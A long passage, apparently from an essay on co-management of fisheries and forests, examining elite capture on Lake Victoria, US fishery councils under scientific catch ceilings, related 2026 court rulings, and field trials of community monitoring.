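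The units also complicate Persha and Andersson's result, because an outside project helped to organise them. The project, funded by the EU, paid for elections, training and public information, but it ended in 2010 and support has been limited since. Outside help at the start may not be enough if nobody replaces it.

*Compliance, corruption and co-management* (Nunan, Cepić and colleagues, 2018) found similar behaviour around the whole lake. This wider evidence matters because four beaches are a small sample and fishers with a grievance may exaggerate. The researchers did 133 interviews at 18 landing sites in the three countries in 2015. They did not ask about corruption, yet about half of the boat owners and crew brought it up when talking about illegal fishing, as did 30 per cent of the traders and processors. Committee members helped to find the interviewees, which if anything should have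 made complaints about the committees rarer.

Interviewees also accused fisheries officers, police and the judiciary of taking bribes. They said that police seized illegal nets and sold them to other fishers so that they could seize the nets again later, and that some officers interfered in committee elections to install people who would collect bribes for them. The fishers who did go to court were often crew members too poor to pay the bribe. The strongest party on a council may therefore be an official who supervises it.

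Legal penalties could still change behaviour. One Ugandan boat owner refused to pay a bribe of 1.2 million shillings, went through the courts instead and was fined 500,000. He told the researchers that he had fished legally ever since.

### Uganda sends in the army

In November 2015 President Yoweri Museveni suspended Uganda's beach units, about 400 of them on the lake, and stopped the work of the government's own fisheries officers. The official reason was corruption. *Fishing for Power* (Kantel 2019) reports that many people at the landing sites saw the order as an attempt to win votes in the coming presidential election. In 2011 Museveni had won 52 per cent of the vote in fishing constituencies around the lake, compared with 69 per cent nationally, and Nunan thinks this may have influenced him. Politicians around the lake commonly stopped enforcement before elections to please voters.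 Both explanations could be right, since the units' corruption was real and gave the government a convenient reason to remove them.

Soldiers took over enforcement in February 2017. According to *From Co-Operation to Coercion in Fisheries Management* (Mpomwenda, Tómasson and colleagues, 2023), they had help from an association dominated by commercial Nile perch fishers, which had been one of the main forces behind the suspension. The association chose two people at every major landing site to report illegal fishing to the army, and its members lent the soldiers boats and engines.

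The fishing rules stayed much the same, but the soldiers applied them far more strictly, and small boats suffered most. In three and a half years the army confiscated 27,880 vessels, about 80 per cent of them a type of paddled boat less than six metres long. The law banned boats shorter than 8.5 metres, so their owners had no legal way to use them. In 2015 paddled boats landed about 35 per cent of the Nile perch catch, and by 2021 they landed 13 per cent. (Their share had been falling before the army came, from about half in 2005.)

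The army reduced illegal fishing. The number of illegally small hooks fell from about 4 million in 2016 to 1 million in 2020, and one kind of illegal net nearly disappeared. But Mpomwenda and colleagues found no lasting gain in catches or exports compared with the years of the beach units. Exports rose until 2019, then fell during the pandemic and reached their lowest point in 2021. Boats with engines and gillnets caught 3 kilograms per net panel per hour in 2015 and 1.8 in 2021, probably because there were too many boats. These figures are missing for eight of the 17 years, and the only people interviewed were eight army commanders. National Geographic reported that stocks seemed to be increasing, but also that some poor fishermen had lost their livelihoods and, allegedly, their homes or lives.

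Some soldiers seem to have done what the committees did. A fisherman with 40 years' experience told Kulturaustausch, a German magazine, that soldiers who found someone with large perch would ask for one for themselves. In July 2026 the fisheries minister, Robert Migadde Ndugwa, forbade soldiers to take confiscated fish and nets to their barracks (Nsubuga, 2026, *Security officers banned from taking illegal fishing exhibits to barracks*). He told them to give the fish to nearby communities and destroy the nets in public.

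One reply to the capture argument is that governments get captured too, and Uganda's experience supports it. Stronger state control of the fishery gave the owners of larger boats armed support against the owners of smaller ones. Nunan and colleagues argue more broadly that where corruption runs through the police, the courts and the civil service, any system for managing fish is likely to suffer from it. So evidence that a council is corrupt isn't enough to show that abolishing it would help.

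The reply excuses councils for being as bad as the alternative, but their supporters usually promise something better. A council can also add one more group that can demand a bribe.

The next version of Uganda's system may openly favour boat owners. Nunan reports that after the suspension, the government approved guidelines that gave boat owners five of the nine seats on each committee, crew two, and fish traders and everyone else one each. When she wrote, the guidelines had not taken effect and landing site committees had replaced the units. In October 2026 the government said it would give such committees some of the soldiers' duties, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Migadde wanted to keep the people already in office without new elections, because fishermen had been electing "ring leaders" of illegal fishing. The draft regulations, which still need Cabinet approval, would also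 stop the registration of new boats for two years and give priority to owners who have been paying licence fees. Each measure has a reasonable purpose, but together they would protect people who already have boats and seats, and leave crew with no early chance to vote anyone out.

### Several centres and one dominant actor

Lake Victoria's formal management structure is a good example of polycentric governance. Beach units, village councils, district or county governments, national fisheries departments, police and courts all have a role in managing the lake, and a regional organisation links the three countries. Ostrom hoped that such overlap would limit the damage when one body failed or was controlled by a local boss.

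Tiffany Morrison and others argued in 2019 that having several centres of governance does not disperse power if one actor dominates all of them. An organisation chart shows how many bodies there are, but not whether the same person can appoint their leaders, cut their budgets or close them.

Ostrom's arithmetic depended on authorities failing independently. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that a president shuts down all three authorities in her example at once, the chance of losing all three rises from one in a thousand to just over one in ten. Adding thirty more authorities would hardly reduce that chance.

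Uganda came close to this. Museveni's order removed both the beach units and the fisheries officers from enforcement, and he also wanted the police involved in enforcement suspended. District governments were poorly placed to resist. Nunan cites research showing that central government limited their ability to raise money and made their senior appointments. Uganda created at least eight new districts a year between 2005 and 2010, and the researchers who studied them concluded that the president had driven the process to help himself stay in power.

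The dominant actor may be a wealthy boat owner rather than a president. He might chair the beach unit, employ the village councillor's son and pay the fisheries officer for warnings about patrols. These bodies would be formally separate, but a crew member with a complaint would face his influence at each one. Having many centres of authority can even help him, because he needs only one of them to block a penalty. Around the lake, village councils sometimes stopped beach units from enforcing the rules, and politicians got arrested fishers released.

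The criticism applies more in some places than in others. A treaty right that the state could not cancel helped the salmon tribes of Washington State more than several additional committees would have. To judge whether a centre is independent, it helps to ask who pays it, who can dismiss its leaders and whether it has ever won a dispute with the strongest party.

### What elites contribute

A second weakness of the capture argument is that councils often need the people who might capture them. Someone has to call the first meeting, write to the ministry and keep going when nothing happens for a year, and the people who can do this tend to have money, education or connections. The residents behind Kristianstad's wetland office did this work, and the study of 130 fisheries also pointed to the importance of leaders. Experienced boat owners' knowledge is also a good reason to have them on a council,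 and such knowledge is the usual argument for giving the fishing industry seats on fishery councils in the United States.

A council isn't captured if its elite runs it for everyone's benefit, though Andersson and colleagues note that some researchers think certain forms of elite capture can benefit the wider community. On the Kenyan beaches, the evidence of capture was the leaders' illegal nets. The fact that they owned boats was only a reason to look for it.

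Still, an elite may serve the community for years and then stop, especially once the resource has recovered and become more valuable. Good early results therefore do little to justify an arrangement in which members cannot remove their leaders.

Even a fair-minded elite may keep most of the benefits. On coral reefs, too, richer fishers have gained more from co-management. But capture is not inevitable. In the review of small-scale fisheries by d'Armengol and colleagues, the few cases that reported on fair sharing or inequality of power showed no clear trend for better or worse. These cases suggest that councils often leave local inequality roughly unchanged, though researchers may have studied fairness mainly where it was already in dispute. Leaving inequality unchanged is less serious than capture, but it would still disappoint anyone who set up a council to give weaker users more power.

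## The case for councils that decide within a limit set by others

If a council's strongest members are likely to skew its decisions, one remedy is to give the council fewer decisions to make. Supporters of this approach want another body to set a limit and the council to decide everything within it. In a fishery the limit is a maximum catch in tonnes, and for an AI agent it might be a safety rule. A fishery council would still decide who gets the fish, when boats may go out and what gear they may carry, and fishers know more about these things than most government scientists do.

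Eight Regional Fishery Management Councils have helped govern ocean fisheries in the United States since 1976. For thirty years they had wide freedom to choose the total catch. In 2006, Congress barred them from setting it higher than their scientific advisers recommended.

### Who sits on the councils, and who can overrule them

Each council covers the federal waters off a group of states or territories, which in most places run from 3 to 200 nautical miles offshore. The Gulf of Mexico council, which covers the coast from Texas to Florida, has 17 voting members, as Judge Brasher explains in *Russo v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling:

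- Five are state officials, one from each state, who run its marine fisheries.
- One is the regional director of the National Marine Fisheries Service, or NOAA Fisheries, which belongs to the Department of Commerce.
- The Secretary of Commerce appoints the other eleven from lists that the governors submit.

Appointed members serve terms of up to three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), each Gulf governor must nominate at least one person from commercial fishing, one from recreational fishing, one from charter fishing and one other with knowledge of conserving and managing fish. The Pacific council also has a seat for a representative of the Indian tribes with fishing rights. The Coast Guard and several other agencies send people who can speak but not vote. The Secretary can dismiss an appointed member only if two-thirds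 of the council recommend it or the member breaks the rules on financial conflicts.

A council's main product is the fishery management plan, which covers catch limits, seasons and permitted gear, among other things. The council votes on a plan and sends it, with draft regulations, to the Secretary, who has delegated this work to NOAA Fisheries. After a public comment period, the Secretary has 30 days to approve, partly approve or reject the plan. If the Secretary does nothing, the plan takes effect. But it can't bind any fisher until the Secretary issues regulations, and the draft regulations don't take effect automatically.

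The Secretary can also write a plan without the council if the council takes too long or won't revise a plan that the Secretary has rejected. Once the Secretary tells a council that a stock is overfished, the council has two years to respond before the Secretary can act in its place.

In practice the councils have worked out the decisions and the government has nearly always endorsed them, although this looks like consultation on the five-step scale of shared power. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a law firm that campaigns against government overreach, requested official records and found only six rules, out of more than 5,000, that the Secretary had ever rejected in whole or in part. Between 2015 and 2024 the Secretary turned down eight of the 287 lists of nominees that governors submitted. The Secretary appointed the governor's first choice more than 82 per cent of the time.

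The foundation represents fishermen who have sued over the councils' structure, and it wants the courts to strike that structure down, so it had a reason to look for such numbers. The numbers still matter because they come from the government's own records, but they don't clearly support the foundation's conclusion that nobody holds the councils in check. The regional director of NOAA Fisheries votes on every council and can warn the other members early that a plan won't pass. If the council then drops or rewrites the proposal, no rejection is recorded. Comparing early drafts with final plans would better measure the government's influence.

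The foundation also argued that the Secretary may reject a rule only if it is unlawful. Brasher and another appeals court have since held that the Secretary may also refuse a plan on policy grounds. The legal power is therefore broad, but officials veto only about one rule in 800, so the formal veto is unlikely to be the main thing that keeps catches down.

### Fishing interests and the charge of capture

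In 1976 the main worry was foreign fleets. *Conflicts Of Interest On Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Cloutier, 1996) describes how competition among American fishermen replaced it, and how the councils spent more and more of their time dividing a scarce catch, often among people who included their own members. Congress also amended the act in ways that weakened the checks on the councils. In 1993 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, after whom the act is partly named, still called them "one of the magnificent experiments of our National Government", but many people without a seat on them thought they were corrupt.

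The best-known figures on membership come from Okey (2003), in *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States*. Between 1990 and 2001 commercial fishing interests held 49 per cent of the appointed seats. Recreational fishing held 33 per cent, and everyone else, including conservationists and scientists, shared 17 per cent. (The figures are rounded.)

These percentages leave out the state and federal officials, who also vote. If the eleven appointees on the Gulf council had matched the national averages, about five would have come from commercial fishing and about four from recreational fishing. Together they would have had nine of the 17 votes, a bare majority. The two groups compete for the same fish, so they would rarely agree on how to share the catch, but they might well agree that the total catch should be large.

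Okey called the system "industry-captured" and thought the dominance of people who profit from catching fish might be the most fundamental reason fisheries management fails. The figures don't establish this, because a council full of fishers may still protect the fish. The shares also barely changed in twelve years, which makes their effect very hard to determine. Okey proposed an experiment in which Congress would reserve more seats for representatives of the general public and researchers would track whether the fisheries did better.

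There are other signs of trouble, but they are hard to attribute to the councils. Commercial fishing revenue fell from $9.3 billion in 1988 to $5.3 billion in 2002, both at 2024 prices, according to Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026). Ocean Conservancy, a campaign group, blames excessive fishing. That is probably part of the explanation, but revenue also depends on fish prices.

The fiercest dispute was in the North Pacific in the early 1990s, when processing plants on the Alaskan shore and factory trawlers based in Washington State both wanted the same fish. The North Pacific council reserved a percentage of the catch in certain fisheries for boats that delivered to the plants. The trawler companies called this the "Shoreside Preference Amendment" and accused council members of acting in their own interest. The accusations led to an investigation by the department's Inspector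 General and a congressional hearing. The dispute was over how to divide the catch, so its outcome didn't have to change the total number of fish caught.

To deal with such conflicts, the law requires members nominated by a governor to disclose certain financial interests. Since 1996 it has also barred them from voting on a decision that would benefit them substantially more than others in the same part of the fishery. The ban would probably stop a processor from voting to send fish to his own plant, but probably not from voting for a larger total catch, because his competitors would gain too. A much stricter rule would be hard to reconcile with the councils' purpose, because Congress wanted people who fish to sit on them, and nearly all of those people have money at stake.

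Congress has also put some limits on how councils divide the catch. The act contains ten national standards that every plan must meet, and one requires any allocation to be fair, to promote conservation and to keep any person or company from acquiring an excessive share. The fairness requirement is much more open to dispute than a limit set in tonnes.

### Setting the catch and dividing it

In the 2003 Pew Charitable Trusts report *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils*, Eagle and others criticized the councils for financial conflicts of interest, a lack of diverse perspectives and a preference for short-term gain. They saw a particular danger in letting one body both set the total catch and divide it.

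In an invented fishery, overfishing starts at 1,000 tonnes a year. Last year commercial boats landed 650 tonnes and anglers landed 450, for a total of 1,100. A council that wants to bring the catch down to 850 tonnes has to take 250 tonnes away from people at its own meeting and decide who loses most. If it leaves the total at 1,100, everyone keeps what they had and the council avoids that decision.

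This temptation differs from the "tragedy of the commons" that the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Hardin imagined a herder on a shared pasture who adds one more cow because he keeps all the profit from it, while everybody shares the damage to the grass. A council can avoid this problem because it can limit all the boats at once. But a high catch brings benefits this year and harm later, when some members may have sold their boats. Some of that harm will fall on people who haven't started fishing yet. Scientists are also sometimes wrong about the stock, which gives members who hope for a higher catch a respectable argument for allowing it.

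When a council only divides a catch limit that others have set, every extra tonne for the commercial boats comes from the anglers, who have seats on the council and will object. If the members can also raise the limit, the two sides can settle their dispute by both taking more, which leaves fewer fish in the water.

Councils don't always give in. The North Pacific council adopted a cap of 2 million tonnes on the combined groundfish catch of the Bering Sea and the Aleutian Islands. The cap has been in force for decades, and Congress wrote it into law in 2004. The trawler companies accused this same council of favouritism, so members who are careful about the total catch may still face suspicion over how they divide it.

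### The 2006 reform

Every council has a Scientific and Statistical Committee, which reviews the evidence on each stock and recommends how much the fishery can safely catch. Before the 2006 amendments, a council could choose a higher figure. Each council must now set annual catch limits that do not exceed what its committee or an equivalent peer review recommends, though it may always set a lower limit. The rule exempts species that live for less than a year and stocks managed under international agreements.

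In the invented fishery, overfishing still starts at 1,000 tonnes. The scientists can't be sure of that figure, so they leave a margin of 150 tonnes and allow 850. The council may now divide up to 850 tonnes. It might give 500 to the commercial boats and 350 to the anglers, which roughly preserves last year's proportions. It might divide only 800, to be careful. If the commercial members insist on 600, the anglers can have no more than 250, and the council can't settle the dispute by handing out 1,100.

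The rule must also be enforced during the fishing season. NOAA Fisheries tracks landings through the year and can close a fishery when it reaches its limit. If fishers exceed the limit, the council's plan may shorten the next season, reduce the number of fish each angler can keep, or subtract the excess from the following year's limit. If the invented fleet landed 900 tonnes, the council might allow only 800 the next year.

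This limit may not be fully independent of the council, because each council appoints the members of its own scientific committee. Members may be academics, independent experts or employees of state or federal agencies, and they too must disclose their financial interests. Crosson studied the committees after the reform and found that the scientists remained agents of the councils and that explicit rules on risk had emerged.

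Such a rule might cap the risk of overfishing that the council will accept at 40 per cent. The scientists then work out how many tonnes that allows for each stock. In the invented fishery, 850 tonnes might carry a 40 per cent risk and 780 tonnes a 30 per cent risk. The council still has some influence over the ceiling because it chooses the level of risk. But if it fixes the rule in advance, members who want another fifty tonnes of one species have to argue publicly for taking more risk in general. This is weaker protection than a fully independent committee would give, but probably much better than letting the members pick a number.

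Dovell (2018), in *Capture of the United States Regional Fishery Management Councils*, an undergraduate honours thesis, tested whether the reform had reduced the influence of fishing interests. Dovell found that fishing interests had no significant influence on catch limits before 2010, when the committees' new role took full effect, and that recreational fishers had a meaningful influence afterwards. Dovell had expected fishing interests to control the limits before 2010 and to lose that control afterwards.

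If Dovell is right, the usual account of the reform is at least partly wrong. But this is one student's analysis, and a statistical test can miss real influence, especially when everyone quietly agrees on a high number. The later result is easier to believe, because anglers could have gained influence below the ceiling or through the councils' power to appoint the scientists, and the reform prevented neither. The thesis gives good reason to doubt that seat counts alone can prove capture, but much weaker reason to think that the councils had no problem before 2010.

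A council can also obey its scientists and still overfish. Suppose the true danger point in the invented fishery is 800 tonnes rather than 1,000. The fleet lands exactly 850 tonnes, as the rules allow, but the catch is 50 tonnes too high. Errors in the other direction cost fishers money. Butterfish, a small species off the Atlantic coast, came off the overfished list after scientists accounted for how habitat and season affected their chances of finding it in surveys. The Mid-Atlantic council raised the quota in 2015.

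Recreational catches are especially hard to measure because they have to be estimated from surveys of large numbers of anglers. NOAA Fisheries has revised its historical estimates and will start using the new figures in stock assessments in late 2026. These estimates help scientists judge the size of a stock. They can also affect how councils divide the limit, because councils look at each group's past catches.

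A limit may also leave out the many fish that die after being caught and thrown back. A group of commercial fishers and fish buyers sued over the limit for South Atlantic red snapper, arguing that it was unlawful because it didn't cap these dead discards and so could lead to overfishing. The judges rejected the claim, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Red Snapper Management Plan* reports. Fishing interests don't always want the loosest limit, and in this case the commercial side asked for a stricter rule.

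### Overfished stocks since the reform

Official reports call a stock "subject to overfishing" if people are catching it too fast now, and "overfished" if too few fish are left, whatever the present catch. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Fishery Stock Status Updates*, the agency decides which stocks belong in each group by comparing a scientific assessment with reference points for that stock.

Official reports from just before the reform classed roughly a quarter of the stocks with a known status as overfished and about a fifth as subject to overfishing. In the report for 2023, the shares were 18 per cent and 6 per cent. The share subject to overfishing fell much further, as one would expect if the limits were responsible, because a limit can reduce the catch within a year, while a stock may need a decade to recover.

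The recent counts are available from Global Seafood Alliance's *Report highlights successful fisheries management in U.S. waters*, for 2022, and from the Congressional Research Service, for the later years:

| End of year | Stocks subject to overfishing | Overfished stocks | Stocks rebuilt since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 48 | 49 |
| 2023 | 21 | 47 | 50 |
| 2025 | 15 | 42 | 52 |

The improvement hasn't been entirely steady. In 2024 the list of stocks subject to overfishing grew slightly while the list of overfished stocks shrank, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*. Only about one stock a year has fully recovered.

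The catch ceiling probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much. Congress had already strengthened the act in 1996, and some stocks on the rebuilt list recovered before the new limits took effect. Many fisheries have restricted the number of boats or given each boat a share of the catch, which could reduce overfishing even without a scientific ceiling. Fish populations also rise and fall with sea temperature and food supply.

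Some of the change may come from how stocks are counted. One of the two stocks added to the rebuilt list in 2022 was there because scientists had changed its reference points. Ten stocks received a status for the first time in 2024, and each addition alters the percentages. There is also no good comparison group, since all eight councils came under the same rule and the exempt stocks are too different. For example, a squid that lives for less than a year responds to fishing differently from a grouper that lives for decades.

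The councils seem to have become better at stopping excessive catches than at bringing depleted stocks back. NOAA, the government agency that NOAA Fisheries belongs to, found that 65 per cent of the stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling population estimates, according to Ocean Conservancy, which is campaigning for stronger rules. At the end of 2025, 49 stocks were in rebuilding, and ten of these were no longer overfished.

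### Two deep cuts in the Gulf of Mexico

Two fish in the Gulf provide better evidence on whether a council keeps control when its most powerful members don't want it to. In 2022 the Secretary told the Gulf council that fishers were taking too many gag grouper. The council asked for temporary limits while it worked on a permanent plan, and in 2023 it approved the plan by 14 votes to one. In 2024 the Secretary adopted the final rule without changes, which cut annual catch limits by around 86 per cent.

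The cut hurt fishermen such as Dominick and James Russo, who own a family fishing business and had fished in the Gulf for about thirty years. Gag grouper was their most profitable catch. They told the court that they had lost a lot of money and would exceed the limit if the law let them. The limit is nearly a textbook example of a binding decision, because it stopped people who openly wanted to exceed it.

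The council had done something similar with greater amberjack. Its plan cut the annual limit by about 80 per cent for commercial fishers and 74 per cent for recreational ones, as Judge Higginson recounts in *Arnesen v. Lutnick* (2026). Ten of the eleven members the Secretary had appointed voted for it.

A council that served only its fishing members would hardly have voted this way. But the members had little room to refuse. NOAA Fisheries had instructed them to end the overfishing of amberjack immediately, and if they had done nothing for two years, the Secretary could have written the plan for them. They could either make the cut themselves, with some say over how it was shared out, or let officials make it. Supporters of outside limits would expect a council to act in that situation.

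The amberjack case also shows how badly the system can work. Government scientists had considered the stock overfished since 2003, and it had a rebuilding plan throughout. It was still overfished when they reassessed it in 2020, although catch limits under the new law had been in place for much of that time. The limits may have been too high, fishers may have exceeded them, or the stock may have failed to recover for other reasons. An 80 per cent cut after two decades of rebuilding suggests that somebody should have acted sooner.

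The ceiling also left the council to decide how to divide the loss, and the commercial boats lost slightly more than the anglers. The difference might reflect the recreational influence that Dovell found or, equally, new estimates of what each group used to catch. A gap of six percentage points in one fishery isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Courts, orders and budgets since 2025

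Commercial fishers challenged both cuts in court, objecting to how the council's members were appointed rather than to the science. Under the US Constitution, anyone who exercises significant federal authority must be appointed as an officer. The President appoints officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. Six of the Gulf council's 17 members, the five state officials and the regional director, were not appointed in any of these ways. The fishers argued that this made the council unlawful and its catch limits invalid.

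The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a similar case in 2024, and the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits followed in March and September 2026, with the opinions by Higginson and Brasher. All three reached much the same result. The councils' power to propose plans is only advice, the judges held, because the Secretary can reject or change what they propose. But the act also gave the councils three vetoes that the Secretary could not override:

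- The Secretary could repeal a fishery plan only if three-quarters of the council agreed.
- A plan that the Secretary had written could not restrict who may enter a fishery unless a majority of the council approved.
- The Secretary could hand certain fisheries to a state only if three-quarters of the council agreed.

These were real powers, and the members had not received them lawfully, so the judges disregarded the vetoes and left the rest of the system alone. The limits for gag grouper and amberjack stood because the vetoes had played no part in them.

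The government had made little effort to defend the vetoes. The Department of Justice (2025) told the Speaker of the House in July 2025 that it would not defend certain provisions of the act. Judge Lynch (2026), writing for the First Circuit in a New England case about lower limits for several species, accepted the argument that the fishermen could not base their suit on vetoes that had not affected the limits. Brasher disagreed with that reasoning, so the appeals courts are divided on who may sue. The amberjack case may not be over, because the fishers' lawyers asked the full Fifth Circuit in May 2026 to rehear it, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges unaccountable, unconstitutional rulemaking*.

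The rulings change little for most fishers, because the councils still draft the plans and the Secretary still nearly always accepts them. They matter more when a council and a Secretary disagree, because the vetoes were the only part of the act that let a council block the Secretary. Chief Judge William Pryor added in the Eleventh Circuit case that a court can't erase a law, so the veto provisions remain in the act unless Congress repeals them. But councils in these courts' territory can no longer rely on them.

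The catch ceiling survived all this litigation. It limits what a council can propose, and the Secretary must also follow the national standards, which require managers to prevent overfishing and use the best scientific information available. A Secretary who wanted a bigger catch than the scientists recommend would have to find legal grounds for it or get Congress to change the act.

The White House has still pushed for more fishing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Secretary to work with the councils on revising the regulation of certain fisheries, and each council sent its recommendations that September. The President also ordered an end to restrictions on commercial fishing in parts of the Pacific that an earlier president had protected as a marine monument, and in February 2026 he did the same for a monument off New England. Councils had long complained that presidents used monuments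 to bypass them on fishing policy, and a president again made the decision here, though many councils wanted the result.

Members of Congress have introduced several bills to amend the act, including one that would make broad changes and another that deals with species moving to new waters. Both were still proposals in April 2026. Congress also controls the funding that the ceiling depends on. The administration asked for $371.4 million in 2026 for the councils and the fisheries science, surveys and data collection that support them, about 10 per cent less than the year before. Congress provided $420.6 million, slightly more than the year before.

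Cuts to surveys could do a lot of damage even if the rules stayed the same. With older or sparser data, a cautious committee would have to leave a wider margin for error, which would reduce fishers' catch, and a less cautious one might unknowingly set the catch limit too high. The councils have asked for more frequent stock assessments because they want less uncertainty in the limits that bind them.

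## Does a well-run council change the condition of the resource?

The argument for governing through councils is that people obey rules they helped to make, and that the fish, trees or grass recover as a result. There is a good deal of evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to test because researchers have to count the fish or weigh the grass both in places with a council and in places without one.

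Researchers have studied this question on a large scale for coral reefs in five countries, forests and water supplies in six countries, and cattle pastures in northern Namibia. The reef study compared places that already had co-management with places that didn't. The other two studies randomly assigned communities to receive help or not. Villages that organise themselves may have healthier forests for unrelated reasons, and random assignment largely removes that problem.

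### Fish on co-managed reefs

Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues (2012), in *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems*, studied 42 co-managed reef fisheries in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. They interviewed 960 resource users and about 150 local leaders and other informants. Divers also surveyed the fish so that the team could estimate biomass, the total weight of fish per hectare of reef.

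The users were mostly positive. Just over half (54 per cent) thought that co-management had been good for their livelihoods, and 88 per cent said that people mostly or fully followed the rules. The fish counts were encouraging too:

| Type of reef | Sites | Fish (kg per hectare) | 95% uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local management | 26 | 177 | 116 to 261 |
| Co-managed | 27 | 350 | 265 to 450 |
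| Closed to fishing | 16 | 619 | 417 to 818 |

The co-managed reefs had about twice as much fish as those without local management. The extra fish amounted to roughly 40 per cent of the difference between an unmanaged reef and one closed to fishing, which is respectable for reefs that people were still fishing.

But nobody assigned these reefs to co-management at random, and the figures for the unmanaged and closed reefs came from parallel studies in the same countries. A remote village might have more fish because few traders visit, and might also find it easier to agree on rules. The data give this explanation some support, since users reported somewhat better compliance further from a market. Co-management may therefore have caused only part of the doubling.

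Cinner and colleagues also asked why some co-managed fisheries did better than others. They tested 22 characteristics of households and communities, including several of Ostrom's principles (Ostrom edited the article for the journal). Users reported higher compliance where penalties rose with repeated offences, and they were more likely to report better livelihoods where key principles were in place. Richer users were also more likely to report gains, though there was no evidence that poorer ones had lost. Yet the principles had little effect on the amount of fish. Access to markets and people's dependence on the sea affected it most.

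Markets plausibly matter because they change how much people gain from catching more fish. A fisher who can sell only to neighbours has little use for a second basket of fish, but once a trader arrives with ice and a truck, every extra fish is worth money. A village council can set the mesh size of nets, but it usually can't set the price of fish in the nearest city or give people another way to earn a living when it asks them to fish less.

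Co-managed reefs had more fish than unmanaged ones, but those that followed Ostrom's principles more closely didn't have noticeably more than the rest. Perhaps a few simple local rules provide most of the benefit and better procedures add little, or perhaps the co-managed reefs were in better condition to begin with. The sample is also small, so the team could have missed a modest effect. More troublingly, Cinner and colleagues suggest that people may organise to exploit a resource as well as to protect it. A council with fair elections and accessible dispute settlement could still decide to fish harder.

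The study also found that compliance on these reefs was lowest under rules that gave local fishers exclusive rights to their waters, even though such rights are usually recommended and seemed to work well for Chile's sea snails. In many places the right to fish depended on membership of a community or clan, and marriages between members and non-members made it hard to settle who had that right. Many communities also had no patrol boats. Several users said that by the time they had paddled or sailed out to challenge intruders, the intruders' motorboats had gone.

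### Monitoring in six countries

Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, tested community monitoring, one of Ostrom's principles, on its own. They introduced it to 400 randomly chosen communities in six countries and compared them with 347 others. Local people learned to check the state of a forest or water source, were paid to report on it monthly or quarterly for at least a year, and shared the findings with their neighbours.

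| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
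| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

On average across the six countries, monitoring led to modest reductions in resource use and modest increases in users' knowledge and satisfaction. The average for resource use combines electricity used by wells, pollutants in water and loss of trees, so it can't be converted into hectares or litres saved. Still, this is some of the best evidence that monitoring, which is on Ostrom's list, can improve a resource even when outsiders introduce it rather than the community.

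In five of the countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities carried out monitoring in every quarter of the year, according to *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, Purohit's policy brief on the trials. In Brazil, fewer communities took it up, and the number fell during the year. Purohit suggests that the organisations running the project had too little local presence and that the water-level instruments didn't work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* describes the same project as carefully implemented, and links the low uptake to physical barriers and to the difficulty of coordinating local leaders or the wider community. Both accounts may be partly right, and in either case the low uptake limited how much water the scheme could save.

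The trials also measured stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of behaviour that damages the resource and their willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia, fell in Peru and showed no consistent change overall. It should have risen everywhere if taking part makes people feel responsible for a forest. The researchers attributed the difference to the institutions each country already had. Peru was also the only country where outsiders were the main threat, and residents who keep hearing that strangers are taking their trees may see less point in limiting their own use of the forest.

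People used less of the resource even though their attitudes hadn't changed consistently. Perhaps they were more worried about getting caught. If so, they might also have moved their cutting elsewhere, a possibility the team in Uganda checked.

### Where the cutting went in Uganda

*Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) studied 110 villages with legal rights to manage a shared forest. Before the trial, these villages met most of Ostrom's principles at least partly. They had clear boundaries, penalties that increased with the offence and ways to settle disputes. But the people who patrolled the forest mostly came from outside and didn't answer to the village. The forests beside the villages were disappearing faster than the national average, so the principles already in place had not been enough to protect them.

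In each village chosen for monitoring, six residents walked set paths into the forest every month. They recorded cut trees, cut branches, grazing animals and charcoal-making, and presented the results at a village meeting with a poster that people could follow without reading. The scheme was a success as a piece of organisation:

- Monitors sent in reports nine times on average over the 12 months.
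- 74 per cent of households said that somebody was measuring the forest, against 28 per cent in the comparison villages.
- 49 per cent attended meetings about the forest, against 37 per cent.

The team's main measure of forest use didn't change. When they looked at different parts of the forest separately, they found some evidence of less clearing around the monitored paths, where 0.2 per cent of the area lost its trees, compared with 0.4 per cent in the comparison villages. That saved about 450 square metres of forest per village, roughly the area of a basketball court. But forest loss rose in areas that the monitors visited less often or not at all, including forest beside neighbouring villages. The additional loss in those areas was about 12,600 square metres per village, 28 times the area saved.

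The estimate of 12,600 square metres is probably too high. The neighbours of two villages had extreme losses, and without those villages the overall increase is much smaller, though it doesn't disappear. If the calculation also includes trees on private land, the net effect is close to zero. The saving near the paths is also uncertain, and depends on how the researchers account for the tendency of neighbouring patches of forest to be lost or survive together.

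Even so, the pattern fits the survey answers. Households in monitored villages were hardly more likely to think that breaking forest rules was wrong, and the official rules stayed the same. Those who had attended meetings thought that neighbours were more likely to notice offences and that penalties were more likely to follow. The meetings may not have caused this, since stricter people may be more likely to attend. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers moved their cutting out of sight. They add that people in neighbouring villages may also have cut more, especially in those without their own forest institution.

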